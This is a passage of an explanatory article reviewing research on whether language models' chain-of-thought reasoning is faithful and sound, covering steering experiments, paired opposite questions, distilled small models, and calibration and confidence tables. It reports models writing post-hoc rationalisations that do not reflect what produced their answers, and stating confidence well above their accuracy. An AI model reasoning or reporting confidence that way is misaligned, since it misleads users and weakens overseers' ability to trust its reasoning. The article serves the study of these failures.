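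Many traces had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In a random sample of 200 traces, GPT-5-mini first labeled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments, and 5, mistakenly, as sound. When the researchers had it judge the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, and they were always more common in logical deduction.

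### What steering leaves open

Cox and colleagues argue that steering doesn't simply break the model's reasoning. If it did, they say, random pushes should have worked as well, and the model wouldn't have produced false premises that fit the new answer so neatly. To make "Messi shot a free throw" plausible, for example, the error has to put the player and the action in the same sport. This argument is a good one for the confabulations, but they made up less than a quarter of the 200 traces. The 108 traces with both faults look much more like the output of a model whose reasoning is broken.

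Alternatively, steering may change the content of the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In that case, the false claim about Messi would be a real cause of the answer, and the trace would be faithful despite being wrong. This doesn't explain the non-entailments, where the reasons stayed true but the answer changed anyway, so something other than the written reasoning changed it. The confabulations fit either explanation, since the text and the answer changed together.

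A simpler possibility is that steering changes the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning. Cox and colleagues added w at every token, including those where the model writes its final letter, so they may have just pushed it to write the letter for "no". They acknowledge this and suggest that future work could separate the two effects by switching off the steering before the final phrase. They do show that w has a meaning, since the words it most favours include "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgement. They interpret this to mean that, before the trace, the model represents something like implausibility rather than "my answer is A", and that this is enough to settle the answer.

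*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this in a setting closer to an ordinary exam. It reports that models from three families encode how correct each option is in the option's last few tokens and the separator after it, which agrees with where Wong and colleagues found their signal. Using this signal to steer the models made them invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers had chosen. This is harder to explain as a general push towards yes or no, because the steering has to favour one option over several others. The effect was weaker on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, as was also the case with forced answers.

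The same design works on decisions other than exam answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool. Predictions made before the first word of reasoning had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it notes that the tool is for volume but reasons its way to using it anyway, and sets the volume to 100.

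As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed no decisions. They also tested Qwen3-4B with and without a reasoning trace. In cases where it would otherwise not have called a tool, the strongest steering on one set of tasks made it call one 62 percent of the time with a trace and 29 percent without. If steering only biased the final choice, a trace shouldn't have made the model so much easier to steer. Writing the reasoning may have helped lead the model to the decision, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

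Steering doesn't work on every reasoning model. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they have already written. Since the two models in the tool experiment were also reasoning models, the difference may lie in the task or the particular model.

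The hardest objection to answer is that steering puts the model in an artificial state. Adding a large fixed vector at every token may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. The experiments show that strong enough steering can change both the answer and the reasoning, but not that the model's own, weaker signal does so without steering. A test closer to normal conditions would copy the activations at the colon from one question into another, as in Wong and colleagues' patching, and then let the model write its reasoning without further intervention.

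Some evidence comes from models that nobody steered. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B, "The car wash is 100 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there. In 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times, and neither clearly 6 times. Letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens barely helped. One trace came close to the point when it raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but it didn't pursue this.

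Jo then used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" at that point for five of the six responses that ended in "drive", so the model may start from walking and occasionally correct itself late. The samples are tiny, though, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even when it could see the tokens of a "walk" recommendation, it got 11 of 16 right when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. The traces may also be faithful records of bad reasoning. The model may have treated the question as one about short trips, weighed the weather and the effort, and decided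 to walk, just as it wrote.

### The same answer to opposite questions

You can also catch post-hoc reasoning without looking inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, with no planted hints. For example, they asked "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes.

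When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 responses. The reason given in a typical trace is that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model should have answered yes for the same reason, but it answered no 126 times. The reason given in the trace this time is that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either trace might seem reasonable on its own, but no single rule would produce both.

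The full test had 4,834 pairs covering 29 properties, such as the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all the questions with the same property and comparison, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from one half.
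- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that bias.

So if a model says yes too often when asked which film came out later, only its failures on questions where the answer is no can count. This rules out most random mistakes. These are the rates they found:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
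| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not instruction-tuned) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

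None of the models with a stated size is small, since the smallest has 32 billion parameters. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the rates of unfaithful pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 were about equally accurate, but 3.7 Sonnet had four times as many unfaithful pairs. More thinking didn't always help. With the larger thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions it had declined with the smaller one, and sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

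Ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern, and they inflated the figures of 3.2 to 19.6 percent in earlier versions of the work. After stricter filtering, one researcher checked a sample by hand and judged about 2 percent of the remaining pairs ambiguous. Letting models answer "N/A" cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate from 7.4 to 4.8 percent but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers also collected many more responses to the suspect pairs, and on average 76 percent still met the conditions.

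An innocent cause within the model is harder to rule out. The order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first question and a different date in the second, each trace may accurately describe the comparison that produced its answer. In the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in about half of the unfaithful pairs, so differences in recall could explain many of them. Arcuschin and colleagues find it suspicious that the wrong fact appears only where it supports the favoured answer. Their stronger evidence is the roughly 18 percent of pairs, also in the typical model, where the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, as with the salt flat.

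They also probed Llama 3.3 70B for the bias itself. A probe using the activations at a colon in the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted how often the model would say yes to each type of question. It accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between types, including types it had not seen in training. This shows that the bias is present before the trace, but not that it drives the answers. The researchers suggest steering along the probe's direction as the next experiment, which would test whether it does.

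## Why the steps read well and are often wrong

Steering can push a small model into inventing a premise, but small models also write false premises without it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave an early description of this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt and had models of many sizes answer new questions in the same style. Models with around 100 billion parameters or more did much better this way. Small models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning and often did worse than when answering directly.

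The table gives accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice tests, AQuA (algebra problems) and CSQA (common-sense questions). Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20 percent.

| Model | AQuA, direct answer | AQuA, with a trace | CSQA, direct answer | CSQA, with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 12.6 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 15.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
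| LaMDA, 8B | 22.8 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| PaLM, 8B | 19.3 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 24.8 | 35.8 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| PaLM, 540B | 25.2 | 35.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

The four small models rarely did much better than guessing, with or without a trace, so they had little knowledge to use in a trace. The lowest score, 4.3 percent, is far worse than guessing, probably because the model often gave no usable answer. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models tended to repeat themselves or never reach a conclusion.

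### The form is easier to learn than the content

Wei and colleagues also asked models to join the last letter of each word in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The worked examples in the prompt spelled out every step, and the model only had to repeat those steps with new letters. PaLM 8B still got fewer than one in five right, while PaLM 62B got about 85 percent. The small model needed more than the right template, because it also had to carry out each step.

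Ordinary training probably widens this gap between form and content. Training on worked solutions adjusts a model's parameters to make each token of the solution more probable. Phrases like "this means that" and "so the answer is" appear in solutions on every subject, so learning them helps almost everywhere, while knowing that anaphylaxis usually speeds up the heart helps with only a handful of questions. There are millions of such facts, and a model with fewer parameters can store fewer of them. The model also learns an assured tone, because the people who write worked solutions already know the answer and rarely have reason to hedge.

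In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on exam questions, factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

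In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic improves on REINFORCE (both are methods of training by reward). ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's answer sounded just as authoritative but was completely wrong. The crowdworkers were in effect rating plausibility, which the imitation model had learned to produce.

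Small models can learn content this way if the training data covers it. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in one factual test, accuracy on that test rose sharply. But they couldn't cheaply make a small model knowledgeable in general.

### What distillation changed

Developers now often train a small model (the student) on the reasoning traces of a larger one (the teacher), a method called *distillation*. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) describes this as more effective than reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the small model alone. The student learns to predict the teacher's trace token by token, so it could in principle learn the trace's layout, its facts or both.

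In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a reasoning trace's structure from that of its content by damaging traces before training a model on them. The model had 32 billion parameters, so it wasn't small. Its average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems was 56.7 percent before training and 66.3 percent after training on 4,618 correct traces. It still scored 63.1 percent when all the traces ended in wrong answers, and 62.0 percent when 70 percent of the digits were replaced with random ones. But shuffling the steps in every trace eliminated the gain, leaving the score at 56.1 percent. Content still mattered at the extreme, as the model scored only 2.7 percent when every digit was randomised.

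The student therefore seems to have learned mainly how to organise a long solution. That was enough because a model of this size could already do much of the arithmetic. A small student might learn the same organisation but be unable to do the arithmetic.

In very small student models, the trace and the answer can be completely unrelated. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on questions that come with the relevant facts. Each training trace named the type of question and quoted the fact needed to answer it. In a second version of the training data, both parts of the trace were wrong but the final answer was right.

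One question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. In the trace from the Llama model trained on wrong traces, the stated fact to use is that he worked for Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, yet the model's final answer is correct. Nothing about Cranwell could lead to that answer, so this trace is very likely unfaithful as well as unsound.

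Training on wrong traces didn't consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of the test problems. A developer who checks only the final answers might never notice that a student's traces are wrong. But this experiment deliberately trained students to write wrong traces, and learning from a good teacher doesn't encourage that in the same way.

Distillation also hasn't entirely fixed the older faults. Small models copy the larger ones' habit of reflecting without learning its purpose. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that distilled models often repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they give no answer, which is close to what Wei and colleagues saw three years earlier.

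Training on long reasoning traces may not be the best use of compute. The traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so the same compute could train a larger model on ordinary answers. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by having one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off. Training on reasoning gave the best accuracy for its compute only on open-ended tasks, and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

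### Sensible reasoning from a wrong fact

A modern small model's trace often has a reasonable structure but contains a false statement. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) looked for such statements in traces from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were to decide whether an expression such as "spill the beans" was literal or figurative in a given sentence. Three of the researchers read samples of the traces and scored separately whether each trace gave the idiom's meaning correctly and whether it reasoned well about the sentence.

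The larger models usually defined the idiom correctly. The 1.5B and 7B models often gave a wrong definition or didn't recognise the idiom, and the rest of their reasoning built on that mistake. To test whether missing knowledge was the problem, Phelps and colleagues put definitions from the 32B model into the prompt. On one dataset, the 7B model's score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 out of 1, and the 1.5B model's from 0.58 to 0.66. On another dataset, where the same wording appears in both literal and figurative sentences, the definitions made no real difference. There, even a model that knows the idiom has to work out from the context which meaning is intended.

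*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of 14 models on medical exams, compares two explanations for the same multiple-choice question, one from Qwen 3.5 9B and one from Qwen 3.7 Plus, a larger model of undisclosed size. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about the same length. They differ on a single anatomical fact, which determines the option each model picks. A reader who doesn't know the anatomy can't tell which explanation is right. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that wrong answers from their models typically have a sound structure but a false premise. They illustrate this with only one question and don't count how often it happens.

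They also asked 2,576 of the questions without showing the options, which tests whether a model can produce a fact as well as recognise it. The accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 83.3 to 46.5 percent, and that of Qwen 3.7 Plus from 89.6 to 60.7 percent, so the gap between them grew from about 6 points to 14. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.8 to 30.1 percent. Part of the drop for Qwen 3.5 9B may be due to its using far fewer tokens, only about 530 per question without the options compared with roughly 5,700 with them. Still, the result suggests why a small model can choose well and explain badly. The options may help it recognise the right answer, but it has to supply most of the facts in its explanation itself.

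Traces like these are unsound but may still be faithful, since a model that gets the anatomy wrong may well pick its option because of that error.

### Right answers with flawed traces

A flawed trace is easier to miss when it ends in the right answer, because checking the answer key won't reveal the flaw. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA 137B reached correct answers on GSM8K, a set of math problems without answer options, and found only one or two that were correct by luck. They warned that flawed reasoning can reach the right answer much more easily on multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers.

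Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tried to measure how often it happens in small models. The study covers 10,734 traces from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of questions. Of these, only ARC, a set of school science questions, is multiple choice. Language models acting as judges gave each step of a trace 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The trace's score is the average over its n steps:

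$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Advani counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8. The table gives the share of correct answers that had a flawed trace.

| Model | ARC (multiple choice) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HotpotQA (combining facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 44.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.4% | 62.7% | 83.8% |

On ARC, 46 to 61 percent of correct answers came with a flawed trace. Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. Without special prompting, about 60 percent of the errors were wrong calculations or misapplied facts, 25 percent were fabrications and 14 percent were invalid inferences. This fits the idea that small models learn the form of an argument more easily than its content.

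The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, however. A three-step trace with one wrong step scores about 0.67 and counts as flawed. A five-step trace with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes, even if the answer depends on that step. A three-step trace with two partly flawed steps also scores about 0.67, so a trace can fail even if none of its steps is wholly wrong.

This makes it hard to compare models that write traces of different lengths. If every step independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 34 percent of four-step traces count as flawed but only 8 percent of five-step traces do. Advani suggests that Qwen's rate is high because it writes longer traces, which have more chances to go wrong. But each error is also a smaller share of a longer trace, so length could raise or lower the rate.

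The main text and the appendix describe the judging differently. In the main text, three models score each step on the three-level scale. Their agreement on 500 steps was 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they were fairly consistent, but they could share the same mistakes. In the appendix, two different judges answer yes or no to whether a supplied context fully supports the step, so a true statement that isn't in the context would count as an error. The main text and the appendix also differ on whether the small models wrote their traces with random sampling switched off.

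The results for GSM8K give another reason for caution. Wei and colleagues read traces on the same set by hand, from a model that was right only 14 percent of the time, and found almost no flawed ones behind correct answers. Advani reports flawed traces behind 44 to 63 percent of correct answers from much newer models. The small models' reasoning may be that much worse, but it seems more likely that Advani's judges were much stricter than Wei and colleagues, who accepted traces with minor imperfections. Advani worked alone, and until someone repeats the study with human readers, the safest conclusion is that flawed traces behind correct answers are common in small models, though the exact share is uncertain.

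Advani describes these models as right for the wrong reasons. But the judges saw only text, so they could assess whether a trace was sound, not whether it was faithful. Suppose a model has to pick the mammal from a trout, a frog, an eagle and a whale. It writes, "Any sea animal that breathes air is a mammal, so the answer is the whale." The rule is false, because sea turtles breathe air and are reptiles, but the model may well have used it. If it did, the trace is faithful even though its reasoning is unsound.

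The previous example and Advani's own would both lose marks, but only Advani's gives much reason to doubt that the trace is faithful. A model has to find 15 percent of 80, writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and gets 12. That is the right answer, but 80 times 0.2 is 16, so the model probably got 12 some other way, as with the right triangle whose hypotenuse changed from 16 to 13 between one line and the next.

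### Asking a small model to check its own work

In Advani's tests, telling the model to check its steps lowered its scores in 78 percent of cases across the three models and three sets of questions. One prompt told the model to verify each step before going on, and the other told it to review its reasoning for flaws after solving the problem.

The self-checking prompt was meant to improve the traces, but it usually made them slightly worse. The average effect was about −0.15 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a trace written without the prompt would score higher than one written with it about 54 percent of the time. The worst effect that Advani reports, −0.33, would raise that to about 59 percent.

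Advani's explanation is that models of this size produce text that looks like checking without doing any. A model that states a false fact will probably miss the error when it rereads its answer, and reviewing gives it more room to add new ones. This seems plausible and matches what *Marco-o1 v2* reports about copied reflection, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Advani points out that under self-checking, calculation errors fell from 60 to 56 percent of all errors, while the shares of fabrications and invalid inferences rose. But when one share falls, the others combined must rise, even if the model makes no more of those errors than before.

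Giving the models outside information worked better on two of the three sets. When Advani added reference material to the prompt, scores rose by 0.23 to 0.43 standard deviations on mathematics and by 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, but hardly changed on ARC. The mathematics gain isn't very surprising, because the added material was a breakdown of the correct solution.

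## Why writing out reasons makes a model surer of its answer

Flawed traces would do less harm if they came with low confidence, because users could then discard the doubtful answers. But models tend to become more confident when they reason first, even when their answers are wrong. "Confidence" can mean at least three things here:

- *Letter probability* is the probability that the model gives to the letter it picks.
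- *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very likely".
- *Tone* is how assured the answer sounds. "It's definitely b" and "I think it's b" pick the same option in different tones.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. A model might give answer b a probability of 99 percent, write that it is 80 percent sure, and introduce the answer with "I think". Some apparent conflicts between studies arise because the researchers measured different kinds of confidence.

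### Measuring calibration

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each 10 points wide. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \, \lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here n is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. The *Brier score* skips the bins and averages the squared gap between the confidence f in each answer and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

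$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90 percent confidence and five with 60 percent, and gets three right in each group. The answers at 60 percent are perfectly calibrated and those at 90 percent are off by 0.3, so the ECE is half of 0.3, or 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90 percent adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60 percent they add 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all ten is 0.285.

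If the model had been 60 percent confident in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped identify the wrong answers. Researchers also use the AUC to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence with and without a trace

Fu and colleagues compared seven models' direct answers on MMLU with their answers after writing a reasoning trace. With a trace, accuracy went up, and so did the average letter probability of all seven models. Part of that increase is reasonable, because models are more confident in right answers and gave more of them with a trace. But confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since the right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

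The table shows how calibration changed from direct answers to answers after a trace. "Same answer" covers only the questions on which a model picked the same option both times.

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer | Brier, all questions | Brier, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
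| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

These Brier scores look too high for the formula above. They probably come from a common variant that sums the squared gaps for all the options, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

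Across all questions, GPT-4o was slightly better calibrated with a trace, while Llama-3.1-8B was much worse calibrated. This comparison is hard to interpret because the trace changed both accuracy and confidence. GPT-4o's confidence rose too, but its accuracy apparently rose enough to make up for it.

Questions that a model answers the same way with and without a trace separate the trace's effect on confidence from its effect on accuracy. Accuracy on these questions is identical in both conditions, so any change in calibration must come from confidence. The ECE on these questions rose with a trace for all seven models, including GPT-4o. Agreement between the direct and reasoned answers could justify more confidence, but ECE compares confidence with accuracy on these same questions, and the gap was still wider after a trace.

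The effect varied a lot among the small models. On same-answer questions, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE more than tripled, while Gemma-2-9B's hardly changed. Gemma's Brier score over all questions even improved. Fu and colleagues say they would need models of more sizes to tell whether model size matters.

Confidence rose in nearly all 57 subjects, and it rose most in the sciences. The worst cases were subjects that need little step-by-step reasoning, such as history and moral disputes. In those subjects, a reasoning trace barely changed accuracy or even lowered it, but models still became much more confident in their wrong answers.

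### How the text raises the probability

Fu and colleagues suggest that confidence rises because the model predicts the answer letter partly from its own written reasoning. If that reasoning argues for c, c is the likely next token whether or not the argument is good.

To see why this inflates confidence, suppose you ask a model the same question many times. In 60 percent of its traces it argues for b, and in 40 percent it argues for c. Each trace ends with something like "so the answer is b", after which the letter is 99 percent certain. Every response then shows 99 percent confidence, although the model's overall chance of answering b is only about 60 percent:

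$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Here x is the question, r is a reasoning trace and y is an answer letter. Most of the model's uncertainty is about which trace to write, P(r | x), but the researcher reads only P(y | x, r), the probability of a letter once the trace has been written.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. A rise in confidence would therefore be justified if it happened mainly on right answers, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite.

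Their study presents the mechanism as a hypothesis and doesn't establish it. They didn't edit any traces to see whether confidence changed with them, and they discuss only two examples. In the anaphylaxis trace, the model's confidence in b was about 10 points higher than without reasoning, although the reasons it wrote had ruled b out. So an argument for an option can't be the only thing that raises its probability. In the toddler and grocery money example, the trace argued coherently for the wrong option, but the model gave that option's letter 94 percent, compared with over 99 percent after correct reasoning, so the probability evidently still reflects some information about correctness.

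Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) give better evidence for the mechanism in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested models that answer questions about images, including Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches, but the model says 3 both with and without a reasoning trace. As it reasons towards 3, its confidence in that answer rises well above its confidence without the trace.

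Reasoning generally made answer probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where it improved accuracy. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, because models were less confident on average when their traces were longer. Welch and colleagues call the effect *implicit answer conditioning*, meaning that the trace contains the answer before the model formally gives it.

They also sampled ten responses to each question and measured how many gave the most common answer. This measure stayed reliable with reasoning and often improved. The example with b and c shows why, since sampling whole responses would recover the 60 percent that a single response doesn't show.

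If this explanation is right, a high letter probability after a trace is weak evidence that the stated reasons led to the answer, because the phrase "so the answer is c" alone could produce it.

### More confidence in its own answers

A model can also become more confident in an answer just because the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models an MMLU question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The table shows how many percentage points higher the small models' confidence was when the answer appeared in their own turn.

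| Model | Probability of replying "true" | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |

Three larger open models and GPT-5.2 also tended to be more confident in answers presented as their own. This is surprising because language models are known to agree too readily with users (sycophancy), which should have had the opposite effect.

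The researchers assigned these answers rather than letting the models choose them, presenting each of the four options in turn to check whether a model's confidence in all four added up to 100 percent. Depending on how they asked, the average total was 135 to 243 percent when the answers were presented as the user's and 198 to 315 percent when they were presented as the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly assume they wouldn't have given an answer without being confident in it. They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it is, which requires nothing extra and improved calibration in almost every case.

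The experiment suggests that asking a model to rate an answer it has just argued for is a poor way to get an independent opinion. It doesn't show how models treat their own reasoning, because none of these answers came with a trace.

Much of small models' overconfidence comes from training rather than from reasoning traces. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, having them answer directly without reasoning first. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.06 before tuning to 0.42 afterwards in its normal chat format, although its accuracy also rose, from 49 to 58 percent. On average across the six open models, tuning added 0.13 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.03.

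### What a stated percentage is worth

A model's confidence can be measured by asking it for a number or by reading the probability of its answer letter. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to test both measures against the right answers, but noticed that a trace containing "the answer should be C" strongly biased the probability of the letter that followed. Asking for a number avoids this problem, and stated confidence was usually a little better calibrated.

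Stated confidence was still too high, averaging 88 percent across 11 models, while accuracy was 79 percent. The only small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned briefly before giving its answer and confidence. The table shows its results in percent.

| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| SAT (reading passages) | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 86.0 | 69.3 |
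| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 88.8 | 33.7 |

The model's accuracy fell by 57 points from the easiest test to the hardest, but its confidence stayed between 85 and 95 percent. The LSAT figure covers only 86 questions, but a gap of 55 points is far too large to be due to chance. People also tend to be most overconfident on hard tests, and Michael and colleagues found the same pattern across the models.

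Small models may still have information about when they are likely to be wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict how often it was right from its activations before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. Another probe could predict the confidence percentage the model would state.

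The two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models encode how likely they are to be right but don't use this when they state their confidence. The separation may be less complete than that figure suggests, because directions found by subtracting average activations had a similarity of up to 0.26.

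Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. This reduced the ECE on mathematics problems from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B. Anyone who could read the activations could therefore get the information missing from the stated confidence, but an ordinary user could not.

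Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When a prompt asked the model both to solve a problem and to rate its confidence, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions fell to −0.63, so they pointed in largely opposite ways. But that prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect must therefore come from the request to do both tasks, not from the reasoning trace.

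### Assured wording and its readers

Most people never see the probability a model assigns to its answer and judge the answer by how it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" in their MMLU answers. Llama-3.1-8B was about equally accurate regardless of how strong its wording was. Of its strongly worded answers, 38 percent were wrong in English and 49 percent on average over five languages. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording.

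Hedging is slightly more informative when models do it unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but most wrong answers had no hedge. Using the wording to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

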